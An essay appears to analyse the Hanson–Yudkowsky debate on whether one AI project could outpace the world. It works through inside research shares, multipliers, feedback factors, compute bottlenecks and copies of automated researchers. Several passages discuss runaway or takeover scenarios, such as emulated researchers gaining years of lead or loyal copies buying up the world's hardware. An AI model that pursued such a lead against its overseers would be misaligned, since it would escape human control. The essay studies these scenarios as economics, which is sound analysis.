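The debaters made predictions about AI that later events have partly tested. One prediction concerned Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to give a computer common sense by entering facts about the world by hand. Lenat had also written Eurisko, the program that changed its own rules and then stalled. He concluded from Eurisko that researchers overrated architecture, and that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little. Hanson found this plausible and saw that it would make a foom driven by a better architecture less likely.

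Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He suggested replacing all the English names in an AI system with arbitrary symbols and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would play just as well, but Cyc would lose almost everything it appeared to know. Hanson answered that a person couldn't hold a conversation either if someone replaced every word with a random symbol. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. Today's AI systems answer questions, write and program without its database. By 2011 Hanson acknowledged that Cyc might have too little content or the wrong kind.

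Lenat's broader point about knowledge has held up better. Training on enormous quantities of human writing made large language models useful in a way no earlier general system had been. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that accumulated human knowledge was less of a barrier than Hanson believed. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly without such knowledge. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a system can play itself millions of times. For work without those features, developers have so far relied heavily on human writing.

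An AI project's reliance on text written by millions of people supports premise 1 only up to a point. The text already exists, and a project can train on it without the writers' further help and, often, without their permission. Premise 1 would limit a project much more if the project needed a continuing supply of new contributions from outsiders.

Yudkowsky expected clever algorithms to matter far more than computing power. He guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996. Hanson expected successes to come when falling hardware costs let researchers apply old methods more vigorously, which describes the deep learning boom quite well. The breakthrough of 2012, an image-recognition network called AlexNet, applied decades-old ideas using graphics chips that made a much larger network practical. Over the next eight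 years, the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months, growing about 65,000-fold.

Scaling does not fully fit premise 1 either. The chips came from a long chain of suppliers, so progress depended on many outside contributors. But once the chips were for sale, a single firm could buy a large improvement, and only a few firms could afford the largest training runs. The gains from scaling were therefore gradual and predictable, even though they did not come from many people each improving one thing.

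The transformer is the best evidence against Hanson's claim that architecture makes little difference, and Yudkowsky's thesis depends on the existence of designs like it. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the design in 2017 as a way to translate between languages. It later replaced older designs for most work with text and spread to images, speech and much else.

Other details favour Hanson. The transformer combined ideas that other researchers had already published, including attention, a method for letting a network weigh different parts of its input, which had been used in translation since 2014. It became valuable over several years, as people built larger versions and corrected many small problems. Google published the design, so anyone could use it. Hanson was clearly right to expect AI designs to converge, as they do in most industries, whereas Yudkowsky had expected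 them to differ so much that one system could hardly use another's improvements.

The models also turned out to be more general than Hanson's picture of separate modules suggests. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020, as one network that predicts text, without building separate modules for translation, arithmetic or writing poems. More data and computing improved most of its abilities together, so there was something close to a single place to improve the system. Hanson can answer that the network learned thousands of modules from human writing, but he would then be giving up the part of his argument that mattered, because a project no longer has to build each module itself.

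People still disagree about how many insights separated GPT-3 from GPT-4. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described GPT-4 as the product of many small improvements rather than a few large ones. Others think most of the difference came from more computing power. Both views are hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's picture of a small team that needs perhaps ten deep insights and an ordinary computer, but neither shows that the improvements had to come from many independent organisations.

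### Why past averages do not settle the matter

All the measurements of firms and countries come from a world in which only people did research. A person can do only so much in a year, so a large amount of research has always required many people, usually working for many different organisations. The data therefore cannot show whether innovation needs many contributors or only a large amount of research.

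Growth economists usually write the relation in terms of the amount of research. In a version that Lucking and colleagues discuss,

(growth rate of *A*) = α*A*^(−β)*R*,

where *A* is the stock of ideas, *R* is research effort, α is a constant, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the stock grows. The number of US researchers has risen substantially over time while productivity growth has not, which suggests that β is above zero. If β is about 1, research effort has to grow as fast as the stock of ideas just to keep growth steady. This fits Hanson's belief that progress takes a great deal of work. But *R* is a total, and it is the same whether the researchers belong to one organisation or to a thousand.

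The firm-level estimates also give implausible results when extrapolated far enough. A firm whose sales rise 0.015% for each 1% of extra research would gain only about 3.5% in sales from ten times as much research. To double its sales by research alone, it would need about 10^20 times as much. The estimates come from ordinary changes in the budgets of ordinary firms, so they provide no evidence about a firm that suddenly has far more research capacity than all its rivals.

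Yudkowsky made a broader version of the objection in 2008. When Hanson offered Engelbart as a precedent, Yudkowsky asked how Engelbart differed from the two things that he thought really had taken over the world, the first replicating molecules and the human brain. An observer who averaged over everything evolution had done would have expected complex new designs to take millions of years, and would have been badly wrong about humans. The tools, cities and industries that Hanson cited all came from human brains, so they are weak evidence about the effects of a change in what does the inventing.

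Two cases in the history of life are a poor basis for a forecast, though, and someone can always claim that the next technology will be another exception. Past averages remain a sensible starting point for anyone with no specific reason to expect a different result. They would still be a good guide to automated researchers if each of the thousands of small insights that innovation needs depends on something only a particular user or engineer can notice, but a poor one if the only obstacle is that each insight takes time to find and human researchers are scarce.

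## How copies of an automated researcher could replace outside contributors

In his reply to Hanson, "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive" (26 November 2008), Yudkowsky first agreed that Engelbart's team could not have outgrown the world, even by keeping its tools secret and selling only services. Software and hardware took too much human labour, and nearly all the people doing that work were outside the team.

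He also thought Engelbart had misjudged what his tools could speed up. Cutting and pasting is much easier than retyping, but most of the work of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments, and a mouse does not help with that. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much effort went into retyping, an expected gain of 20% would shrink to 2%. Inventing better tools depends even more on thought, so little of the gain would have led to new inventions.

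### One per cent of the progress

Yudkowsky wrote that if a firm creates only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work improves the total by only 0.5%. Trade secrets don't change this much, because they only add a small private advantage to progress that mostly comes from outside. He imagined a firm facing a world with a thousand times as many brains. If a 50% gain in productivity led to a further gain of 10% and then one of 1%, the firm would do about 1.67 times its old work, while the rest of the world would do a thousand times the firm's old work.

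He thought this would change if the tool were itself a mind that could take over more and more of the thinking outsiders do. The firm would then be replacing its outside contributors, which it could not do by improving a fixed number of engineers.

The arithmetic needs two quantities. One is the project's inside share, *s*. The other is the *research multiplier*, *m*, which is how many times more the project's own research produces than before automation. If the project used one unit of progress a year before automation, outsiders supplied 1 − *s* of it and the project supplied *s*. Afterwards the project supplies *sm*, so its total speed is

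(1 − *s*) + *sm* = 1 + *s*(*m* − 1).

For a project that starts with an inside share of 1%, this gives:

| Research multiplier | Total speed | Inside share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.005 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 1.09 | 9% |
| 99 | 1.98 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.99 | 50.3% |
| 1,000 | 10.99 | 91% |

Multiplying the project's own research by ten barely increases the total speed of its progress. At a multiplier of 99, the project's own research contributes as much to that progress as everyone else's does. As the multiplier rises further, outside research matters less, and doubling the multiplier comes closer to doubling the total speed.

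The multiplier needed for this parity is (1 − *s*)/*s*, where *s* is the project's starting share, so it falls quickly as that share rises. It is 9 for a project that starts at 10% and 3 for one that starts at 25%. The estimates of research spillovers between US firms imply that a typical firm's inside share is about 6%, which gives a multiplier of about 15. A leading AI developer's share may be well above or below 6%, since it employs many of the field's best researchers but also depends on other companies' chips and on published methods.

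Premise 2 of Hanson's argument, that one project contributes only a tiny share *s*, describes *s* before automation. Yudkowsky accepts that *s* is small then but argues that it could grow.

### Whether inside work can stand in for outside work

The formula adds inside work to outside work, so it assumes that a discovery by one of the project's copies is worth as much to the project as the discovery it would otherwise have taken from an outsider.

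The result depends enormously on this assumption. At the opposite extreme, every advance needs inside and outside work in fixed proportions. However hard the project works, it then has to wait for outsiders, and its total speed stays at 1. Economists often use a case in between, in which each doubling of inside work adds the same percentage to the total. In that case the total speed is *m*^*s*. For a starting share of 1%:

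| Research multiplier | One-for-one substitution | Case in between | Fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.005 | 1.004 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 1.05 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10.99 | 1.07 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 1,001 | 1.12 | 1 |

In the middle column, the project would have to multiply its research by about 10^30 to double its speed. The spillover estimates for firms have the same form, which is why they gave absurd results when extrapolated to a firm with vastly more research.

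Copies of an automated researcher seem most likely to replace outsiders one for one in work done at a keyboard. If a copy finds a better training method that the project would otherwise have learned from a university's paper, it fully replaces the university's contribution. Copies cannot so easily replace a customer who discovers an unexpected use for the product, or a chip factory that learns how to reduce its defects.

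In *What if we could automate invention?*, the economist Matt Clancy explains what happens if some of the work has no substitute. He simplifies a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, and measures technology in steps, each allowing ten times as much energy use as the one before. Each step takes twice as much inventive work as the last. In his model, the number of human inventors doubles every century, so civilisation advances one step a century.

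Suppose each step of invention takes twice as much work as the one before. If robots do all the work and each step lets the economy build ten times as many of them, each step takes a fifth as long as the last. The next four would take 20 years, 4 years, about 10 months and about 2 months. But suppose invention consists of many essential tasks, and robots take over 2.3% of the remaining ones each year. People who lose their old tasks move to those that are left. With population growth of 0.7% a year, the number of people on each remaining task grows 3% a year and doubles in about 23 years. Each step then takes about 23 years, whether robots do 1% or 99% of the tasks.

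Clancy says the most critical assumption is that all the tasks are essential. If robots can make up for fewer experiments by analysing the data more thoroughly, the outcome looks much more like full automation. He thinks people would remain an important bottleneck for a large subset of innovation tasks.

Clancy's example is about the whole economy, but it makes Yudkowsky's reply more precise. The project's copies must either do all the work that the next improvement depends on or find a way around the parts they cannot do, but they do not need to do everything else the rest of the world does.

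### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky explained the feedback by comparing it to the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. Physicists use *k* for the average number of further splittings that one splitting causes. Yudkowsky's post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* used *k* as a model for self-improvement. In this debate, the *feedback factor* *k* is how much further improvement each unit of improvement causes.

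If *k* is below 1, one unit of improvement causes *k* more, which causes *k*² more, and so on. The total is

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*).

If each round of improvement is *k* times as large as the one before, the total gain is twice the original when *k* = 0.5, 10 times when *k* = 0.9, and 100 times when *k* = 0.99. When *k* reaches 1, the total has no limit because the rounds no longer shrink.

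Fermi built his pile from layers of uranium and graphite, and calculated that it would reach a self-sustaining chain reaction between the 56th and 57th layers. His team then withdrew a neutron-absorbing rod a little at a time. The radiation rose and levelled off after each pull except the last, after which it doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down 28 minutes later. After that last pull, *k*, the average number of new fissions caused by each fission, was 1.0006. If *k* had been 0.9994, the radiation would have levelled off again, so a tiny change in *k* determined whether it kept growing.

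The inside share *s* matters because a project's private improvements can speed up only its own work. Yudkowsky compared a firm that produces 1% of the progress it uses to a nuclear pile in which only 1% of the uranium can take part in the reaction. Let *r* be the feedback factor the project would have if it produced all the progress it uses. Its actual feedback factor is then *k* = *sr*. The table shows the total improvement that eventually results from one initial unit of improvement.

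| Inside share | *r* = 0.9 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | no limit |
| 100% | 10 | no limit |

A project with *r* = 1.5 can run away, but its feedback would go unnoticed at an inside share of 1%. It passes the threshold for runaway when its inside share reaches two-thirds, which takes a research multiplier of 198 if it starts at 1%. On Yudkowsky's account, decades of modest feedback in ordinary firms are therefore weak evidence about a firm that does most of its own research. Someone who thinks *r* is below 1 can accept this argument and still expect no runaway.

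A *k* above 1 does not imply a fast takeoff either. At a *k* of 1.0006, the reaction takes about 1,155 rounds to double, which would be 96 years if each round of AI improvement took a month. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) makes a similar point about Fermi's pile, which needed the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that come out late to sustain its reaction. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give a *k* of 1.0006, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. For an AI project, changing software on computers it already has is like the immediate neutrons, and waiting for somebody to build a chip factory is like the late ones.

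The same report describes three cases. If *k* is well below 1, AI research stalls because each gain takes exponentially more effort. If *k* is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up a world economy in which no single AI contributes more than a tiny fraction of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. If *k* is far above 1 and the feedback is quick, one system pulls ahead.

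Hanson read part of the report in 2014 and concluded that Yudkowsky's case rested mainly on the importance of architecture, which Hanson still thought mattered little. But even if he is right about architecture, copies of an automated researcher could multiply a project's research. They would make thousands of small improvements, which is how Hanson thinks progress happens, but all within one project.

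Yudkowsky knew that the comparison with uranium was loose. Uranium atoms all split in much the same way, but a programmer cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. One reader objected that Fermi could use a tested theory to predict which layer of the pile would make the reaction self-sustaining, and that Yudkowsky had no equivalent for AI.

Economists have since tried to supply one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strongly better algorithms lead to still better algorithms when the supply of human researchers and chips is fixed. They multiply three quantities:

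- how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows;
- how much more research gets done when AI is more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without more outside input. If it is below 1, algorithms improve more and more slowly unless someone adds researchers or chips. The product plays the same role as *k*, since in steady growth the loop multiplies the effect of outside inputs by 1/(1 − *k*). Complete automation does not guarantee a product above 1, because new ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

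Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with an index that combines many benchmarks, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor. With their values for the other two quantities, *k* reaches 1 if each extra point makes AI research about 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9%, based on a survey of engineers whose answers they think were too optimistic. That gives a *k* of about 0.6 and a multiplying effect of about 2.4. They expect the 9% figure to rise. One of their inputs, the response of research to better AI, is close to a guess. Their data come from across the industry, so a single project that gets much of its progress from outside would have a lower *k*.

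METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities and employs two of the paper's contributors, published a note explaining the decision to avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. Some people apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to accelerate growth, or for research without people. On the loosest definition it is already happening, but *k* could still be 0.1 or 1.1.

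### Why software researchers can be multiplied

A project that wants a hundred times as many human researchers may not find that many in the world. Each one had to be educated separately for about twenty years. New staff also have to learn how the project works, often in person, as in the foreign subsidiaries David Teece studied.

A trained AI model is a file that can be copied, so the developer pays for the training only once. Every copy starts with everything the model learned, and adding one costs only the chips and electricity to run it. In 2008, Carl Shulman described a similar case in comments on one of Hanson's posts about emulated brains. He imagined a mind that does a hundred years of study in eight hours and then splits into a million copies, each with that education and each running a thousand times faster than a person.

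Copies of today's models do not automatically share what each one learns during a task. But the project can record a useful discovery in shared files or train the next model on it, so the discovery can reach every copy without each one being taught separately.

A project can also use the same chips to run many copies of an automated researcher slowly or fewer copies faster, within limits set by the hardware. Speed is valuable when each step depends on the last, because extra researchers cannot do those steps at the same time.

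The project can also improve the copies themselves. Cunningham and colleagues treat the effective number of AI researchers as *KC*^γ, where *K* is the computing power used to run them, *C* measures their capability and γ is the relative value of capability. Earlier studies imply that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3, in units where gaining one point on the capability index has the same effect as running 16–35% more copies. Gaining ten points would have the same effect as running 4.5 to 20 times as many copies. The range is wide partly because the estimate combines two studies of different tasks and older models.

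The same model can be used to estimate how much of its research a project would have to hand over to AI researchers. If the project spends its money efficiently, the gain in research from one more point is roughly γ times the share of the research budget spent on running them. For the gain to reach the required 15% or so, that share would have to be about half if γ is 0.3, and about the whole budget if γ is 0.15. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. Since no share can exceed 100%, it must have been 1% or less at the start, but the reported growth doesn't show how close OpenAI is to half.

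The number of copies a project can run is roughly the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) its chips can process in a day, divided by the number a person gets through in a day of reading, thinking and writing. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), from the research group Epoch AI, applies this method to OpenAI's GPT-5. Its calculation gives about 7 million digital workers, although its summary speaks of tens of millions. Both figures cover only the tasks that GPT-5 could do, which the article calls a narrow set.

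Seven million workers would be 1,400 times the staff of a laboratory that employs 5,000 people. With a research multiplier of 1,400 and a starting inside share of 1%, a project would move about 15 times as fast and produce about 93% of its own progress. OpenAI's actual research multiplier in 2025 was far below 1,400, because GPT-5 could do only part of a researcher's job and OpenAI also needed its chips to serve customers. But the calculation shows that chips would allow a very large multiplier if the copies could do the whole job.

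The supply of chips has also been growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold in two years, from the equivalent of about 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also finds that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to the leading developers' models. If outsiders had equally good models, they could run more copies than any one project, so a project's advantage from running copies depends on having a model that others lack.

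Forecasts of the number of copies go further than the estimates. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2025, has a leading company running about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, equivalent to 50 million people thinking at normal speed. In the forecast, the copies use only 6% of the company's computing power, while their experiments use 35%. That may be a sign that experiments could become the limit long before thinking does. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* makes a more modest prediction, that each leading American laboratory's effective workforce will grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two. Starting from 5,000 workers, growth to 50,000 would be a multiplier of 10, and growth to 500,000 a multiplier of 100. For a project with an inside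 share of 1%, a multiplier of 10 would make almost no difference, while a multiplier of 100 would double its speed.

### Bringing the supply chain inside

Yudkowsky extended the argument from researchers to everything they depend on. In "Total Nano Domination", he noted that a software firm buys its chips from Intel and its electricity from a power company. If the firm keeps its discoveries secret, it cannot make the chips or electricity better or cheaper. Its improvements build on one another only through work it does in-house, so the more it does in-house, the higher its feedback factor.

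His example was molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. Such a factory could make its own parts and solar cells and would need little from anyone else. But he expected several countries to get there gradually, with factories that could make a quarter of themselves, then half, then 99%, so no country would necessarily gain a sudden lead. Designing and debugging the products would still take many engineers.

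He then added emulated human researchers to the same world. Suppose one team gets them working a day before anyone else and runs them at ten thousand times human speed. An hour then gives the researchers more than a year to work on making themselves faster. If they reach a hundred thousand times human speed, the next hour gives them over eleven years, so the one-day lead becomes a lead of many years of research.

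The speeds come from the assumption that extremely powerful computers already exist. Yudkowsky acknowledged that if the first emulations ran at a hundredth of human speed, the team would gain no special advantage. He did not expect the scenario to happen, but used it to argue that races become less stable as each competitor does more of its own research and manufacturing. He also conceded that a 50% advantage would not grow much if every group still got most of its research from others.

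Hanson answered the same day with passages from his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky". He thought futurists tend to imagine self-sufficient space colonies, factories and minds because humans evolved in small self-sufficient tribes and have not come to terms with how much they now rely on strangers. Small isolated groups do become more capable over time, he wrote, but small groups that trade do too, and stay far ahead.

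The argument fits the history of trade well, but no group in that history could create skilled workers at will. People gain from specialising because each has time to learn only a little, and a project with millions of copies of an automated researcher could specialise internally. In a comment under Hanson's post, Yudkowsky conceded that automation would probably increase gradually, and that automating one operation gains little while people still control many of the others. This supports Hanson's position, since a project that becomes self-sufficient slowly would keep needing outsiders for a long time.

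### Hanson's exception for brain emulations

In his 2014 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson himself made an exception that is relevant to copies. He said he could see a plausible story in which emulations of human brains brought sudden gains, because an emulation that almost works is not much use. He also said an emulation might move a lot of intelligence from humans to machines at once, without anyone having to create that intelligence.

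Both reasons follow from his view that a mind consists of a great many modules. A team that writes software has to build them all, whereas a team that copies a working brain gets them all at once and doesn't need to understand how they work.

Robin Hanson did not think that brain emulations would let one team take over the world. In "Emulations Go Foom", posted on 22 November 2008, he expected dozens of groups to try to build them once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The first success would attract enormous investment, and he found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead. The leader would then have to make its emulations cheaper than human workers, which he expected to happen mostly through many small improvements, and wait months or years for regulators and customers to accept them. Its owners might make trillions and a leading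 country might dominate as Britain once did, but information would leak and rivals would catch up.

Shulman replied in the comments that the first team could choose a few experts who shared its aims, copy them, and turn a field of thousands into one with millions of loyal workers. The copies could buy up much of the world's hardware and find further improvements together. Hanson doubted that they would stay united, since twins fight and ideological movements split. He added that a team seeking profit would choose people for sanity and earning power rather than extreme loyalty. Shulman answered that the team could test copies thoroughly before relying on them, and restore an earlier saved state of any that had changed.

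In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman argued that competition would favour groups of copies whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups could cooperate on a scale that no human firm can match. Whether copies of today's models would stay unified depends partly on whether they remain identical after working on different tasks.

Like emulations, today's automated researchers acquire skills that people already had, because developers train them on human writing. Both can also run in as many copies as the chips allow.

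An emulation is nearly worthless until it works, so the first team to succeed would gain a whole human mind that nobody else had. Language models, by contrast, are useful before they fully work, and companies have sold several generations of them. Rivals have learned from each generation what was possible, and its sales have brought in money for the next. This progress looks much more like Hanson's slowly improving software, even if it has been quicker than he expected.

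Models' abilities are also uneven in a way that a copied person's would not be. Cunningham and colleagues note that recent models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but still fail most tests of complex debugging. An emulated engineer could do both about as well as the original. A project that depends on models therefore still needs people, who can't be copied, for the tasks the models do badly.

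Hanson's first reason could still apply to complete automation, even though it does not apply to the models as products. If every research task is essential, as in Clancy's example, a system that does 99% of them is worth buying, but progress is still limited by how fast people do the rest. The self-sustaining loop begins only when the last 1% is automated, so the first project to automate it would have an advantage over rivals with nearly complete systems. But this requires the remaining tasks to be bottlenecks right up to the end. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth can become explosive before automation is complete, provided that the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Research would then accelerate while people were still doing some of it, and there would be no single day on which the first project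 to finish pulled away from the others.

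## What copies inside one project cannot supply

Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson depends on copies being able to replace outsiders one for one. If they can, a project that starts with an inside share of 1% matches everyone else once its research multiplier reaches 99. But 99 times as many researchers may not produce 99 times as much research, and copies may not be able to provide everything outsiders do.

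### Duplicated effort

When two researchers make the same discovery, the second adds almost nothing. Economists usually account for this by assuming that research output grows in proportion to *N*^λ, where *N* is the number of researchers and λ lies between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles output. If λ is 0.5, doubling it raises output by only 41%, and a 99-fold gain requires about 9,800 (99²) times as many researchers.

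Economists have little evidence about λ in AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a value of 3/4 for research in general. The table applies three values of λ to a 1,400-fold increase in researchers, which is the increase that Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers would allow. The last column assumes the project starts with an inside share of 1%.

| λ | Researchers needed for a 99-fold gain | Gain from 1,400 times the researchers | Inside share after that gain |
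|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 times | 1,400-fold | 93% |
| 0.75 | 458 times | 229-fold | 70% |
| 0.5 | 9,801 times | 37-fold | 27% |

With the same chips, the project produces most of its own progress if λ is 0.75 but about a quarter if λ is 0.5.

A project can avoid some of the penalty by using its chips to run fewer copies faster, because a single fast researcher doesn't duplicate anybody's work. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the 1,400-fold increase consists of 28 times as many researchers, each thinking 50 times as fast. Output then rises about 265-fold instead of 37-fold, provided the copies don't spend their time waiting for experiments.

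Copies may also duplicate one another's work less than people do. Researchers in rival organisations often repeat work because their employers keep results secret, whereas one project can share the same information with every copy and give each a different task. Trammell (2026) adds that copies presumably won't leave to start competing firms, in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He expects that replacing human researchers with machines will bring a large one-time jump in how many can usefully work at once.

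Even so, Trammell thinks the usual formula overstates what adding researchers can do. With a fixed λ, it implies that a project can reach any speed by adding enough of them. In his example, no number of today's engineers using today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. He therefore proposes that a project's tools for dividing up work and combining the results limit how many researchers it can use at any moment.

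If those tools improve as fast as the supply of copies grows, the limit never matters. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, Trammell still expects an explosion, though a slower one. If they only keep up with ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Past AI research gives some support to the optimists about copies. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report estimates of how many times AI software doubles in efficiency each time research effort doubles. The central estimates for three branches of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. Researchers duplicated one another's work throughout the period, so these estimates already account for duplication. Chan and colleagues calculate that if returns stayed that high after full automation and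 nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

This quantity is roughly the feedback factor of a project that produces all the progress it uses. A project would need an inside share above 53% to run away if its figure were 1.9, and above 83% if it were 1.2. Trammell accepts that the estimates are informative, but they come from years in which the staff of leading laboratories doubled or tripled annually, so they provide little evidence about a workforce that suddenly grows several hundredfold.

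### Experiments and computing power

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research computing for experiments and 10% for the final training of models it released. If each researcher needs a certain amount of computing for experiments, any copies beyond what the project's chips can support will sit idle.

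Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. For researchers and computing, σ is the percentage by which a firm raises its computing per researcher when researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. If σ is 0, the firm needs the two in fixed proportions. If σ is below 1, they are complements, so a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes.

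Suppose a project divides its research spending evenly between researchers and computing for experiments, then adds researchers but no more computing for experiments. Ignoring duplication, its research output rises as follows.

| σ | 99 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | no gain |
| 0.5 | 1.98-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.8 | 5.3-fold | 16-fold |
| 1 | 9.9-fold | no limit |
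| 2.58 | 35-fold | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on four AI developers: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Each of their 27 observations covers one firm in one year between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated the number of staff, their wages, the price of renting chips and the computing used for research. They checked how computing per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing.

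Whitfill and Wu's baseline calculation gave σ = 2.58, which makes computing and researchers good substitutes. But an experiment on a small model may not show what will work on a large one, and the largest models have grown enormously. They therefore repeated the calculation, counting how many experiments a firm could run at close to the size of its largest models. This gave σ = −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

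The two results differ because the price of computing fell while the price of a full-sized experiment rose faster than wages. In both calculations, firms spent a shrinking share of their research money on wages. Spending a larger share on computing as it gets cheaper suggests that computing can replace workers, while spending a larger share on full-sized experiments as they get more expensive suggests that firms can't manage without them.

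Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they set it at a third of training computing for every firm in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of full-sized experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories give teams random amounts of labour and computing, or at least ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as much of each.

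Copies might also learn more from each experiment. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research could improve the extrapolation. If a test at a thousandth of full size were as informative as a full-size test, a project could run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu point out that such a fixed gain would not change whether progress eventually accelerates. To change that, the copies would have to keep getting better at extrapolating as the largest models grew.

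Some experiments also take a long time no matter how many chips a project has. Chan and colleagues say the longest training runs take three months or more, and Trammell notes that many steps in a run have to wait for earlier ones. A project can keep improving a model it has already trained, or make training more efficient, but Chan and colleagues don't know how much either would help.

If experiments turn out to be the scarce input, a project's share of AI progress will depend more on its share of the world's computing power for experiments than on how many copies it can run. Several developers and cloud companies own large numbers of chips, so this would restore much of Hanson's premise 2. It would be a weaker version than his because it would involve a handful of large owners rather than a vast number of contributors.

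### Weak researchers and outstanding ones

Cunningham and colleagues' formula for the effective number of AI researchers treats a gain in ability as equivalent to running more copies. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, thinks this kind of equivalence fails. If enough weak researchers always added up to a strong one, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same reasoning applies to a million copies of a mediocre model.

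His own model divides AI research into tasks. *Efficiency* is the amount of work a chip does on tasks that AI can already perform, so it determines how many automated workers a project has. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can perform. If only efficiency improves, the project gets more of the work it already has plenty of, while people remain the bottleneck on everything else. Improving only capability spreads the same number of automated workers over more tasks. Progress keeps accelerating only if both improve quickly enough.

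Tadepalli estimated a return for each of the two, and each return has to be above 1. He measured capability by METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. He combined this with data on how long METR's test tasks take people, and found that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

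His central estimate of the return is 3.45 for capability, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases. He says this figure is not the probability that an explosion will happen. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of cases.

This result is surprising after the Radford example, since it suggests that AI's abilities are growing fast enough and that the doubt is over how quickly copies become cheaper to run. But Tadepalli measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Radford's advantage was probably in choosing what to work on, and a longer time horizon doesn't show that a model can choose as well as he did. Tadepalli also still assumes that quantity can make up for quality within a single task, and he leaves out the computing needed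 for experiments.

Hanson's side can argue from this that a project with a great many mediocre copies still needs the best researchers outside it. But outsiders keep that advantage only until somebody trains a model as good as those researchers. A project that had trained a model equal to Radford could run as many copies of it as its chips allowed, while outsiders would have only Radford himself.

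### Copies that think alike

A project that copied an outstanding researcher a million times would also copy that researcher's blind spots. Trammell says that even if every instance of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, their biases would be highly correlated. He thinks a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it.

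Statistics gives an idea of how much this could cost. Suppose *n* researchers each judge how promising an idea is, and the correlation between any two researchers' errors is *c*. Averaging their judgements is then as good as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a million copies are worth just under ten independent judges, and with 0.5 they are worth two. The calculation applies to matters of judgement, such as which line of research to pursue. It matters much less when the project can simply test an idea, because a thousand copies with the same bias can still run a thousand different tests.

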